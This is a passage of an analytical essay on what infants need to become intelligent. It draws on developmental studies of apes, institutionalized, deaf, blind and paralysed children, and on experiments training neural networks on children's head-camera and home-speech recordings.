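If a bigger brain simply made humans better at everything, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people and communicating with them. Children use these skills to learn their culture's knowledge, which eventually makes them much better than apes at physical problems too.

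The tie on physical tasks depends partly on how the researchers averaged the scores. Using a stick was a single trial but counted for a quarter of the causality score. Without it, the children average 80% on causality and the chimpanzees 63%, and their totals for the physical tasks become 73% and 67%. The social result depends heavily on copying, which had only three trials but counted for a third of the social score. In one of them, which used a tube with food inside, the apes bit the tube and tried to break it, while the children did what the experimenter had done, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007). Leaving copying out reduces the children's social lead from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still much larger than their physical lead.

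Herrmann and her co-authors acknowledge another interpretation of the causality results. Children may be better at understanding unseen causes, such as another person's intention or the hidden food that makes a container rattle.

Age is a more serious problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, four times as old as the children. Equal scores after such different amounts of experience don't show that the two species learn equally well. The tests measured only competence, and a child who matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee at two and a half may well have more capacity for physical problems too.

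### Three explanations of the difference

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. To count nerve cells, she dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension and counts the cell nuclei in a small sample. She found that a human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, of which about 16 billion are in the cortex. These numbers are close to what one would predict by enlarging a smaller primate's brain by the rules that hold for other primates. She estimates that a chimpanzee's cortex has around 6 billion nerve cells. An elephant's brain has about 257 billion, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex.

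Some genetic evidence supports this view. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues inserted *ARHGAP11B*, a gene found only in humans, into marmoset fetuses, and the fetuses' cortex grew larger than normal. But the number of nerve cells cannot be all that matters. Herculano-Houzel estimates that orangutans have more cortical nerve cells than chimpanzees, yet orangutans did worse on the physical tasks, even after Herrmann and colleagues allowed for age. Another group counted about 37 billion nerve cells in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number.

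A different explanation is that humans have a learning algorithm that apes lack. This is hard to rule out, because nobody can yet write down the algorithm that either humans or apes use. But there is little direct evidence for it, and the extra cells alone might explain much of what a new algorithm would.

Herrmann and colleagues favour the view that humans inherit a talent for learning from others. They predict that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop "few distinctively human cognitive skills". That seems likely, but a talent for learning from others cannot fully explain those skills, because somebody had to discover what the others know.

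These explanations can be combined. A larger cortex might improve learning in general, and a strong interest in other people might direct that learning to where it is most useful. Each explanation is consistent with the argument from infants, because a larger brain means more compute, and an algorithm or an inborn interest in people is software. But they have different consequences for AI. If size explains the difference, then a threefold increase in scale was enough to turn an ape's abilities into a human's. That would be encouraging for those who want to enlarge existing systems, but only if those systems already learn roughly the way an ape does.

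### Children brought up in institutions

Testing what experience contributes means keeping the learner the same and making the experience poorer. Romania had done this to thousands of children by placing them in state institutions. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes earlier studies of institutionalized children in several countries, which found that those adopted at older ages tended to have lower IQs. But families may have chosen the healthier or brighter children first, so these studies could not show that the institutions caused the lower IQs.

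The Bucharest Early Intervention Project dealt with this by assigning children at random. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) describes how the researchers examined 187 young children in six institutions, excluded 51 for medical reasons, and drew numbers from a hat to assign the remaining 136. Half stayed in institutional care, and half moved to foster families at an average age of 21 months. The researchers had recruited these families themselves because Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time. For comparison, they also followed 72 children of the same ages who lived with their own parents.

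In both columns of scores below, 100 is roughly the expected score for an average child of that age. The 42-month score comes from a test of infant development, and the 54-month score is an IQ.

| Group | Score at 42 months | IQ at 54 months | Children tested at 54 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to stay in an institution | 77.1 | 73.3 | 51 |
| Assigned to foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 | 59 |
| – placed before 18 months | 94.4 | 84.8 | 14 |
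| – placed at 18–24 months | 89.0 | 86.7 | 15 |
| – placed at 24–30 months | 80.1 | 78.1 | 22 |
| – placed after 30 months | 79.7 | 71.5 | 8 |
| Living with their own parents | 103.4 | 109.3 | 45 |

Foster care raised IQ at 54 months by nearly eight points. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested the participants again at 18 and found a gap of nine points. That gap probably understates the harm done by institutions. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that many children in the institutional group later moved to some kind of family, since the researchers had promised not to interfere.

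The evidence on age at placement is weaker. Children placed before two averaged 85.8 at 54 months and those placed later averaged 76.4, a difference of borderline statistical significance. With a cutoff of 20, 22 or 28 months instead, the difference could easily be due to chance. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* adds that studies like this have trouble separating the timing of deprivation from its length, because children who leave later have also been there longer. The comparison with children raised by their own parents was also not randomized. The institutional children had weighed about 570 grams less at birth, so deprivation may not account for the whole gap of 28 to 36 points.

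The institutions had light and sound, and a child lying in a cot there received about as many bytes through its eyes as a child in a family kitchen. By Nelson and colleagues' description, the child lacked conversation, varied things to do and adults who responded to it. All the children ate, slept and used the toilet at the same times, whatever any one of them wanted. The foster families did not give lessons to make up for this. Jenna Somers reports in an article on a later analysis that the intervention was meant to improve relationships between children and carers, not IQ.

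A foster home also changes a child's food, sleep and stress, which affect the growing brain directly, so the trial cannot separate the harm done by poor data from the harm done by damage to the learner. But children with an average IQ of 73, though seriously behind, can still learn a wide range of things, and even the worst institutions did not reduce them to the level of an ape. Premise 1 needs a qualification: infants reliably become general intelligences if their upbringing gives them a certain minimum, and they do better with more.

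### Growing up without a language

More than nine in ten deaf children in the United States have hearing parents, few of whom can sign when the child is born. Some of these children spend years with loving families and plenty to see, but almost no language. Studying them is in some ways a cleaner test of the effects of missing experience than studying children raised in institutions, because they lack one kind of data rather than nearly every kind.

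In a 2002 paper, Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi compared two groups of deaf adults who had all begun to learn American Sign Language as schoolchildren. One group had been born deaf and had learned hardly any language before that. The other had heard and spoken English until they lost their hearing. After many years of signing, the adults who had once spoken English were far better at judging whether sentences in sign language were grammatical. The advantage came from an early start with any language, spoken or signed, so the structure of the data matters rather than the sense through which they arrive.

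Growing up without a conventional language can also affect how people handle numbers. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned such a language and communicated with gestures of their own. They had jobs, handled money and lived among people who could count. Yet when asked to lay out as many objects as they saw in front of them, they got close but were not reliably exact for numbers above three. Unschooled hearing Nicaraguans could do the task. Infants may have an innate sense of rough quantity, but understanding large exact numbers appears to depend on learning a list of number words that other people invented.

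The case of a larger group of deaf Nicaraguans seems at first to show the opposite. Until the late 1970s, most of them lived apart from one another. Then a school in Managua brought together about fifty deaf children, and several hundred more followed over the next few years. The teachers had little success teaching them to lip-read Spanish. But the children pooled their home gestures in the playground and on the bus, and these gestures grew into a new language.

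Younger children built much of the language. In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked signers to retell a cartoon in which a cat tumbles down a steep street. Hearing people who gesture as they speak show the rolling and the descent in one movement, and the oldest signers usually did the same. Signers who had joined the school later were more likely to make one sign for rolling and another for going down. Splitting an event into parts lets a signer recombine them, as English speakers do with "roll down", "roll up" and "walk down". The later children had learned from older signers who seldom split events this way, so they added structure that was mostly missing from the signing they saw.

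This strongly supports the view that children's software contributes a great deal, but the children did not create the language alone. Deaf people who can gesture only with their own families develop much simpler systems. The new language took a community and more than one generation of pupils, and it is still unclear how much one isolated child could invent. As the language grew, it also improved its users' thinking. Jennie Pyers and Senghas found that the older signers, then in their twenties, were worse than the teenagers at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Two years later, the older signers had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and they did better at the task.

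### Blindness, deafness and paralysis

Almost all the data in Yann LeCun's estimate of what a child takes in is visual, but, as Dwarkesh Patel noted, blind people are as generally intelligent as anyone else. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed a blind girl called Kelli, who at three used "look" sensibly, to mean exploring with her hands. When told to "look up", she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. Marina Bedny and colleagues later found that blind adults sort verbs such as "glance", "stare" and "peek" by meaning much as sighted adults do.

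Deaf children whose parents sign learn to sign on about the same timetable as hearing children learn to talk. So a child can do without sight or without sound, as long as people can still communicate with it in language. It is harder to say whether a child could do without both from birth. Turing relied on the example of Helen Keller, but she lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, after she had learned to say a few words. By the earlier estimates of waking time, she had already had several thousand hours of sight and sound.

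Studies of children with severe motor impairments help show how much movement a child needs for normal intellectual development. In one form of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, children can sit but never walk. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested children and adolescents with the disease and found normal intelligence, with some signs of a verbal advantage in adolescence. In the 1960s Thérèse Gouin-Décarie studied infants whose arms or legs were malformed because their mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy. Most of them still learned, at about the usual age, that hidden objects continue to exist. These results are hard to reconcile with any theory that says thinking must develop from crawling and grasping.

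But nearly all these children could still turn their eyes, call out, smile and later ask questions, and their parents brought them what they wanted. A child who cannot walk to the window can get someone to carry them there. Their success shows that children can learn without full use of their limbs, but not that they could learn by watching alone.

### Does the learner have to act?

In the best-known experiment on this question, Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark until they were strong enough to walk well, then put them in pairs into a striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked in a harness attached to one end of a pivoting bar. Its movements carried the other kitten, which sat in a gondola at the opposite end. Both saw much the same stripes, but only the walking kitten controlled the movement.

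After about ten days, Held and Hein tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and a drop on the other. The kittens that had walked always stepped down on the shallow side, while those that had ridden seemed to choose at random and did not put out their paws when lowered towards a table. Since its publication in 1963, the study has served as evidence that perception needs action.

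Critics have pointed out that the gondola did more than take away control. A passenger could move its head and legs a little, but most changes in what it saw had nothing to do with those movements, so it may have learned that moving made no difference. It may also have stopped paying attention. Richard Walk and colleagues tested this in 1988 with kittens that could not move about but had toy cars to watch. These kittens also learned to avoid the deep side. Held and Hein's passengers recovered after two days of running around in a lighted room. The gondola experiment is therefore good evidence that an animal learns poorly when another moves it about, but not that a still, interested observer learns nothing.

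One can measure control over what happens next. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, study how children and adults choose actions to find out what causes what, and find that both are sensitive to how controllable and how variable an effect is. Their title refers to a quantity called empowerment:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the learner's action, S′ is what the learner observes next, and p(a) is how often it chooses each action. I(A; S′) is the information, in bits, that the action gives about the observation. The maximum is the largest value of I(A; S′) that the learner can reach by changing how often it chooses each action.

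Suppose a ribbon ties a baby's foot to a mobile overhead. If the mobile moves every time the baby kicks and never when it lies still, the baby's choice between two actions determines which of two outcomes occurs, and its empowerment is 1 bit. If the ribbon sometimes slips and a draught sometimes moves the mobile, so that the outcome fails to match the action one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If a motor turns the mobile regardless of what the baby does, empowerment is zero. Carolyn Rovee-Collier showed that babies two or three months old kick far more when the ribbon is attached than when the mobile moves by itself.

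The kitten in the gondola had hardly any control over where it went, and a child in an institution with fixed mealtimes had little control over its day. But the kittens that watched toy cars learned even though they had no control over the cars, so control is not always necessary.

Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, describes work by the psychologist Chen Yu, who fits toddlers and parents with eye trackers while they look at picture books together. Toddlers learned words more efficiently when they did the pointing than when they followed a parent's lead. This is probably because an unfamiliar word could refer to anything on the page. If the child has just pointed at a hedgehog, the parent knows what to name and the child knows what it was attending to.

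### Does anyone have to respond?

Around 2000, Patricia Kuhl, who studies speech at the University of Washington, invited nine-month-old American babies to twelve 25-minute sessions, five hours in all. Quartz reports that one group played with a native speaker of Mandarin and could afterwards tell Mandarin sounds apart as well as babies from Taiwan. Other babies got the same speaker, songs and chatter on television or as a sound recording, and they learned nothing measurable.

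The sounds were nearly the same in each case, so the difference must come from how the babies used them. But this does not show that a person has to be in the room. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff found in 2014 that two-year-olds learned new verbs about as well from someone responding to them on a video call as from someone present, but did not learn them from a recording of a person talking to another child. In 2018 Kuhl and her colleagues let babies start short Mandarin videos by touching a screen, and found signs of learning in those who did so beside another baby.

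Dana Suskind, a surgeon in Chicago, noticed something similar in deaf children she fitted with cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. Some learned to understand speech fairly easily and others struggled, as WXXI News' *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026) reports, and she came to believe that back-and-forth exchanges with parents explained much of the difference. Kuhl's experiment is stronger evidence, because Suskind's patients also differed in other ways that affect the outcome, including their age at the operation.

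Suskind, in *AI Is the Ultra-Processed Food of Childhood*, describes a "social gate" in the infant brain that for millions of years opened only to other humans. She warns that AI systems and social robots can open it too, because they can make eye contact, show emotion and take turns. If she is right, anything that behaves enough like a human can open the gate. She also insists that no algorithm can replicate the effect of a loving carer. This is harder to reconcile with her warning, but it may be true if the open gate lets infants take in many things that a robot does badly.

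This kind of gate is part of the infant's software. A baby that ignores a television may be saving its effort for sounds that matter to it. Other learners need not work that way. A computer, for example, can learn to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin using only recordings. Kuhl's result therefore shows what data human babies will learn from, but it is weak evidence about what data any possible learner would need.

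### Gopnik's case for exploration and care

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, has done much to connect these findings with AI. She writes in a column for the Association for Psychological Science that children are "active, experimental learners". In laboratory games, she and her colleagues gave four-year-olds and adults a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. The children were better than the adults at discovering an unusual rule, such as that the machine lights up only when two blocks are on it together. Adults tended to stick to the more obvious idea that a single block is enough.

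Her explanation is the care that children receive. Most attempts at something new fail and some are dangerous, so an animal that has to feed itself does better to rely on what it already knows. A child can explore for years because adults feed it, protect it and clean up after it. On this view, carers not only provide words to copy but also create the conditions that make exploring worthwhile. Willem Frankenhuis and Gopnik suggested in 2023 that hardship may lead children to stop exploring earlier. That might be part of what happened in the Romanian institutions, though the Bucharest trial did not test it.

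Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, uses three stories to contrast children with machines, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. She told the first two at a talk in Los Angeles that the John Templeton Foundation describes. The golem is a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker's control, and she thinks people wrongly see AI this way. In the stone soup story, travellers promise to make soup from stones, and villagers add carrots, onions and chicken until it is delicious. Gopnik compares the villagers to the millions of people whose writing and feedback go into a language model. She regards such a model as a cultural technology, like print or a library, not as a mind.

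She distinguishes imitation, or learning what others already know, from innovation, or discovering something new. She said that four-year-olds are "incredibly good" at problems that require a new idea, adults are less good, and large models are "terrible". Her judgement of the models is the weakest part of her case, though her view of how children learn does not depend on it. Such judgements go out of date quickly, and a system that fails at one kind of game may not fail at other kinds of discovery.

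When someone at the event asked Gopnik what would change her mind, she named a system that could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result. She compared this to the intelligence of a two-year-old. Such a system would still run on software, data and compute. Gopnik therefore objects to how developers now combine these, and she leaves open the possibility that a machine could do what a child does.

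### Whether anything is needed besides software, data and compute

None of these studies refutes the argument from infants, because none shows that a suitable program would fail even if it could act, see the results and deal with people who responded to it. The apes differed from children in their brains, and so in software, compute or both. The institutional children and the deaf children without language lacked data, and some of them may also have suffered harm to the brain. Blind children and paralysed children managed with fewer ways to perceive the world or act on it. A body and an upbringing matter a great deal to a child, but as far as anyone can tell, they matter because they provide data and keep the child healthy.

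The amount of data a learner needs depends on whether it can choose what to observe, so data should not be treated as a fixed pile. Suppose a child wants to know how far a cup can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls, and must distinguish between 1,024 positions. If the child tries the middle position first and then halves the remaining range each time, ten trials are enough. A child who only sees cups in random positions would need about 2,000 of them, on average, to find the answer as precisely, because most would be far from the tipping point and the child would learn nothing from them.

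The passive child eventually learns too, so in this case being able to choose only reduces the amount of data needed. In other cases, more observation is not enough. If two lamps always come on together, watching them for a year will not show whether one switches on the other or a hidden timer controls both. Someone has to unplug a lamp to find out, though it need not be the learner. Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Gopnik found that two-year-olds who watched an adult try two objects on a machine then picked the one that worked. A person who reads about an experiment benefits from it in the same way, and libraries hold many such reports.

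Culture complicates premise 3 for the same reason evolution does. A count of the words a child hears leaves out the work of earlier generations, who spent thousands of years choosing and improving what those words convey, just as it leaves out how evolution prepared the learner. The Nicaraguan adults without number words had everything they needed to discover counting but did not. A machine trained on human writing gets much of the same help from earlier generations that a child does.

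The findings are therefore compatible with the claim that software, data and compute are enough, but they weaken the case for premise 6, because none of the text and video that developers own was produced in response to their system's actions. A stored collection may happen to contain the results of whatever the system would have tried, but a smaller collection is less likely to. A machine meant to learn from as little data as a child does would almost certainly have to help choose that data, at least by directing its attention and asking questions, and the rule for choosing would be part of its software.

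## What current architectures learn from a child's own experience

One way to test the argument from infants is to record what a child sees and hears, train a network on the recording and find out what it learns. If the network learns something, the recording contained enough information for a learner with that software to learn it. A failure is harder to interpret. The software may be inadequate, but a camera also misses things the child could use, such as the weight of a cup or the result of dropping it.

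### Matching words to things

In the SAYCam project, three young children wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week from roughly 6 to 32 months of age. One of them, an Australian boy called Sam, supplied the data for a study that Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University published in *Science* in 2024. According to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024), the team used 61 hours of video, or about 1% of Sam's waking hours. They paired 600,000 frames with the 37,500 utterances that people in the room made at the time.

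The network turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, with all lists the same length. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less alike if they had not. A single pairing can mislead, as when a parent said "You like the string" while Sam was looking at a shape sorter. But over thousands of pairings, the word "ball" coincides with the sight of a ball more often than it would by chance.

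The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames and checking which frame it matched to the word. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* reports that the network was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the pairings of words and frames before training, the score fell almost to chance, so the network had depended on words and sights occurring together.

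Lake points out that a word heard in a messy living room could refer to any toy, the couch, a colour or the time of day. Some psychologists have argued that children could not solve this problem so quickly without an innate understanding of how language works. Sam's network had no such understanding built in, but it learned to match some words to what they referred to from a tiny sample of his life.

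The network's learning was narrow, though. The main test covered only 22 words, nearly all names of things, and used frames from Sam's own videos. In a test of 64 words that used photographs of unfamiliar objects against a white background, the network scored about 35%. It also received the utterances as written words, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound, which is a large part of a baby's task.

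The original result did not depend on Sam being unusually easy to learn from, or on one choice of network. In 2025 Vong and Lake used software to transcribe more than 500 hours of video from all three SAYCam children. Networks with several architectures learned to match words to objects from each child's recordings, though what they learned varied from child to child.

### Finding words in speech, one day at a time

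The Princeton recordings from American homes let Raviv and colleagues start with sound. They built a "learning agent", a network that starts with random parameters and has to learn that speech has parts. Its encoder assigns each 20-millisecond slice of sound to one of 512 categories, which it forms itself by predicting hidden stretches of speech from the rest. A transformer decoder then predicts the next category from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next token.

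The researchers trained a separate agent for each of eight children, using the speech from that child's home in its original order. At the end of each simulated day, the agent replayed speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to come up. Once a week, the researchers tested it on the following week's speech.

The agents learned to distinguish 36 to 38 of the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) into which the researchers divided English. The agent for a child the researchers call Coral missed only the "zh" in "measure", which was too rare in the data. It also learned thousands of words in 24 months of simulated time. The researchers compared agents with children on 649 words from a checklist on which parents recorded every month what their child knew. On average, the agents reached milestones such as knowing 10% or 50% of the list within 22 days of the children.

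Replay was essential. Coral's home provided about 10 million words a year, but an agent that heard each day's speech only once learned hardly any words. With five exposures a day it still learned poorly, and it needed 25 to 30. Since an older child's simulated day contained eight hours of speech, 25 exposures meant 24 replays, or 192 hours of speech, every night. To match this, a toddler who sleeps for twelve hours would have to replay speech continuously at sixteen times its normal speed.

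Nightly replay of speech is less absurd than it sounds, because cells in the brains of sleeping rats replay the animals' routes at several times the original speed. But nobody has found infants replaying anything like 192 hours of speech a night. The experiment shows that this network needs a great deal of repetition, but it cannot establish whether a child needs as much.

The agent probably also needs more speech than a child does. With 30% of Coral's daily speech, or roughly 8,000 words a day, it learned only 80 of the 649 words by 24 months, and with 10% it learned none. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues recorded American children with small wearable devices and estimated in 2017 that the average child hears about 12,000 adult words a day. Many children therefore hear no more than 8,000, and they still learn to talk.

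### How close the match with children really is

Raviv and colleagues counted a word as learned once the agent had confidently predicted its sounds 15 times, whereas the parents' checklist recorded whether a child understood the word. An agent that has learned "ball" in this sense can predict how the word usually continues after "ba", but it cannot pick out a ball. The two curves therefore measure different things, even where they coincide.

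The agents also never heard the families' own voices, because the home recordings were full of echoes and background noise. The researchers had software transcribe the recordings, then generated new speech from the transcripts. For each home they used a mixture of eight adult female voices, with 30% of the speech in a voice matched to the mother's. They checked the generated speech by transcribing it, and regenerated it up to five times if the new transcript differed too much from the original text.

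This removed a hard part of the problem. Software trained on other people's speech had already separated words from the noise of dishes, televisions and siblings, and the new voices then pronounced each word fairly consistently. An agent that learns from such speech benefits indirectly from far more data than one household provides. But the process also removed the natural rhythm and emotion of the parents' speech, which may help real children learn.

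A more serious problem for the comparison is that the researchers adjusted three settings to each child's own vocabulary record:

- They set how often the agent updated its parameters according to the age at which the child understood 50 words.
- They chose 25, 30, 35 or 40 daily exposures, whichever gave the closest match to the child's progress.
- They timed the point at which the decoder began to learn quickly to match the age at which the child knew about half the checklist.

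Children reached the halfway point at ages ranging from about 12 to 22 months, and the agents reached it at similar ages, largely because of how the third setting was chosen. No setting directly fixed how steeply vocabulary grew around the halfway point, and the agents matched the children only partly on this measure. They tended to start late and then learn faster than the children.

After 16 months, the comparison also relies partly on estimates. The parents' forms no longer covered which words the child understood at that age, so the researchers extrapolated each child's curve. For three children they extrapolated the agent's curve too, because the usable speech lasted for only 14 to 20 months of simulated training.

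The researchers also report strong agreement between the agents and children in the order they learned nouns, which the three settings do not control directly. This is better evidence that the agents have something in common with children, although any learner that depends on how often it hears a word would show some agreement. The firmest result, which does not depend on this comparison, is that the same software found the sounds of English and many word forms in speech from eight homes without being told where any word began.

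### Learning to see by predicting the next moment

At first, networks trained on children's video learned less successfully than networks trained on pictures from the internet. In 2024 Emin Orhan and Lake trained several networks on about 200 hours of video from one child in the SAYCam dataset. Across a range of visual tasks, the best reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had selected and labelled. A toddler's camera, by contrast, swings about and repeatedly records the same few rooms.

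A group at Stanford has since narrowed the gap by changing what the network has to predict. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used BabyView, a newer collection of 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, mostly between five months and three years old. At ten waking hours a day, that is about three months of experience.

Their network, the Zero-shot World Model, learns from pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. The program divides each frame into 1,024 small square patches. The network sees the whole first frame but only 10% of the patches in the second, chosen at random, and has to fill in the rest. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise the average of

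‖f₂ − f̂₂‖²

where f₂ is the real second frame and f̂₂ is the network's prediction of it. The double bars mean that the program takes the difference at every pixel, squares it and adds up the results.

About a hundred scattered patches of the second frame are enough to show what has moved and how far, but not what a room looks like, so the network has to get the appearance of things from the first frame. Even 10 patches out of 1,024 reduced the network's error by 65%, compared with seeing none of the second frame. To predict well, the network must learn how things move, and in particular which parts of a scene move together.

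"Zero-shot" means that the network performs a task without examples of it or training for it. To get an answer, the researchers change the network's input slightly, compare its predictions with and without the change, and combine the differences. They call these steps perturb, compare and aggregate.

Suppose a picture shows a mug on a table, and the task is to find all the pixels that belong to the mug:

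1. **Perturb.** The program takes a patch of the mug and places it about 30 pixels to one side in an otherwise hidden second frame. It also leaves the corners of the picture where they were, as a sign that the camera has not moved. The network then predicts the rest of the frame. Because the parts of an object moved together in its training videos, it predicts that the whole mug has moved and the table has not.
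2. **Compare.** The program works out how far each point has moved between the original picture and the predicted one. It does this with a second, simpler perturbation: it adds a small white dot to the first picture and finds where the dot appears in the network's prediction of the second.
3. **Aggregate.** The program keeps the points that moved far enough, repeats the process for eight directions and combines the results into one outline.

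Other tasks use the same steps. To judge which of two points is nearer, for example, the program gives the network a pair of pictures taken from slightly different positions, like the views from two eyes. It follows a white dot from one picture to the other, and the nearer point shifts more.

On this task, the smaller of two versions, with about 170 million parameters, was right 94% of the time. It followed points from one frame to another about as accurately as the best systems trained for the purpose on labelled examples, when those systems also saw only two frames. It was also close to several specialised systems at finding the outlines of objects, though SAM 2, which learned from a huge number of human annotations, did better.

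Aw and colleagues then trained the network on 132 hours from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. The recordings cover only about 13 days of waking life and show far fewer places and objects than the full collection. The network did about as well as before on most tasks. It also did about as well when it was trained on the clips once in order of the child's age, with clips mixed only within a day or less. Networks often lose old skills when they learn from data in order, but one child's days may resemble each other enough to prevent this.

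### The same recordings with different software

For the study's most useful comparisons, Aw and colleagues trained two other systems on the same 868 hours of recordings. V-JEPA 2, developed at Meta, follows Yann LeCun's approach of predicting abstract descriptions instead of pixels. DINOv3, also from Meta, learns from single images by producing consistent descriptions of different views of the same image.

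Neither was designed to answer these questions without further training, so the researchers used a simple matching method. To follow a point, for example, they looked for the patch in the second frame whose internal description was most similar to that of the patch in the first. They tested their own network the same way, which makes the comparison fairer.

The first score in the table is the share of points the system located accurately enough, averaged over five standards of accuracy. The second is the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. The third measures how well the predicted outline of an object overlaps the real one, and a perfect match scores 1.

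| System trained on BabyView | Following points | Judging depth | Outlining objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot World Model, by perturbing and comparing | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
| Zero-shot World Model, by simple matching | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.417 |
| V-JEPA 2, by simple matching | 21.5% | 68.0% | 0.373 |
| DINOv3, by simple matching | 34.9% | 72.8% | 0.484 |

V-JEPA 2 did worse than the Zero-shot World Model on all three tasks, even though it was the larger network and learned from the same video. A lack of information in the recordings therefore cannot explain its poor results. The Zero-shot World Model got much better results from them with a different objective and a different way of using what it had learned. However, DINOv3 outlined objects better than the Zero-shot World Model when both used simple matching.

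Simple matching may also underestimate V-JEPA 2. Meta's own version, trained on vastly more video, scored lower than the BabyView version on depth and outlines, and its 46.6% on depth was no better than guessing. Its internal descriptions probably hold information that matching cannot extract, since the extra video is unlikely to have made the system so much worse at seeing. When the researchers trained a classifier with labels on top of the BabyView version, it chose correctly among 400 human actions 54% of the time and among 1,000 kinds of picture 53% of the time. V-JEPA 2 had evidently learned a good deal from the children's video, but in a form that matching could not use.

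A test of simple physics avoids some of this difficulty. Each item shows a hand and one or two objects on a table, and the system is told where the hand will be a moment later. It then has to predict, for example, that pushing one object into another will move the second one, or that an object will fall when its support is removed. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to what happened than to the starting picture. Meta's version of V-JEPA 2 was right 96% of the time, but the version trained on BabyView was right only 37% of the time. The Zero-shot World Model's score dropped much less, from 98% when trained on 7,000 hours of varied video to 94% when trained on BabyView.

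V-JEPA 2 and the Zero-shot World Model make different kinds of prediction, so 37% and 94% are not directly comparable. Comparing each system with its own earlier score is safer, and by that measure V-JEPA 2's performance dropped much more after the switch to children's video. But V-JEPA 2 also lost far more data in the switch, so even this comparison is not quite fair.

The cleanest evidence that the training objective matters comes from an experiment by Aw and colleagues. They kept their network's architecture, size and recordings the same but hid 45% of each frame, instead of 90% of the second frame and none of the first, so the network still saw the same number of patches. Its score for judging depth fell from 94.2% to 73.8%, and its score for outlining objects fell from 0.496 to 0.213. Replacing the children's video with eight times as much varied video raised the depth score only to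 98.1%, so for judging depth, the small change to the objective mattered more than the large change to the data.

### What the researchers supplied, and what they did not test

The Zero-shot World Model starts with no knowledge of mugs, but people wrote the procedures that get answers out of it, such as moving a patch to find an outline or following a dot to judge depth. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given children circuits that do a similar job, and they note that such short procedures could easily fit in the genome. They also consider that children might learn the procedures.

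The procedures count as software, so they do not weaken the claim that the right software can learn a lot from a child's data, but they limit it to particular abilities. A general learner has to work out how to use what it knows on tasks nobody prepared it for, but this network had a procedure written for every task in the study.

Aw and colleagues did not test object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. That requires memory, and their network sees only two frames at a time. They tested the network on the effects of weight in only 12 scenes and judged the results by eye. It predicted, for instance, that a heavy object would push a light one along, but a light object would stop against a heavy one.

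The network also makes a single prediction even when several outcomes are possible. If a ball might roll left or right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a blurred mixture of the two. This blurring matters little over a fraction of a second, but it would make planning for the next minute very difficult. The study does not cover naming things or choosing what to do, and it does not directly compare what the network learns with what children of the same age can see.

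### Putting sight and language together

A child learns what things look like and what people call them at the same time. In May 2026, researchers from Meta, Stanford, the University of Tokyo and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris introduced the EgoBabyVLM Challenge to test whether vision-language models (VLMs), which handle pictures and text together, can do the same. The models must use around a thousand hours of video from cameras on the heads of babies and young children to describe the world.

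Leading models fell short of expectations when they had to handle real, cluttered footage instead of curated data, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* ("Even the most advanced AI is not yet as clever as a baby"). The researchers take this as a sign that babies have different mechanisms for learning quickly from little information.

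Another possible reason is that parents seldom describe what is in front of a toddler's face, whereas people write captions to describe pictures. In 2025 Alvin Tan, Bria Long and colleagues used software to measure how well speech matched the view in children's head-camera videos. They found that clear matches, such as someone saying "look at the ball" while a ball was in view, were rare compared with the datasets that developers use. A model trained on captions relies on such matches. A child can also follow a parent's gaze or remember a word until its meaning becomes clear. Children can also point at something and get an answer from a parent, which a network trained on recordings cannot do.

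The EgoBabyVLM results are therefore good evidence that current vision-language methods depend on clean data, but weaker evidence about what a new method could learn from the same footage.

### Grammar from a child's ration of words

Language models can learn a surprising amount of grammar without visual input. In 2021 Philip Huebner and colleagues trained a small transformer called BabyBERTa on 5 million words of speech to children. It did about as well on grammar tests with simple vocabulary as RoBERTa, a standard model trained on roughly 6,000 times as many words.

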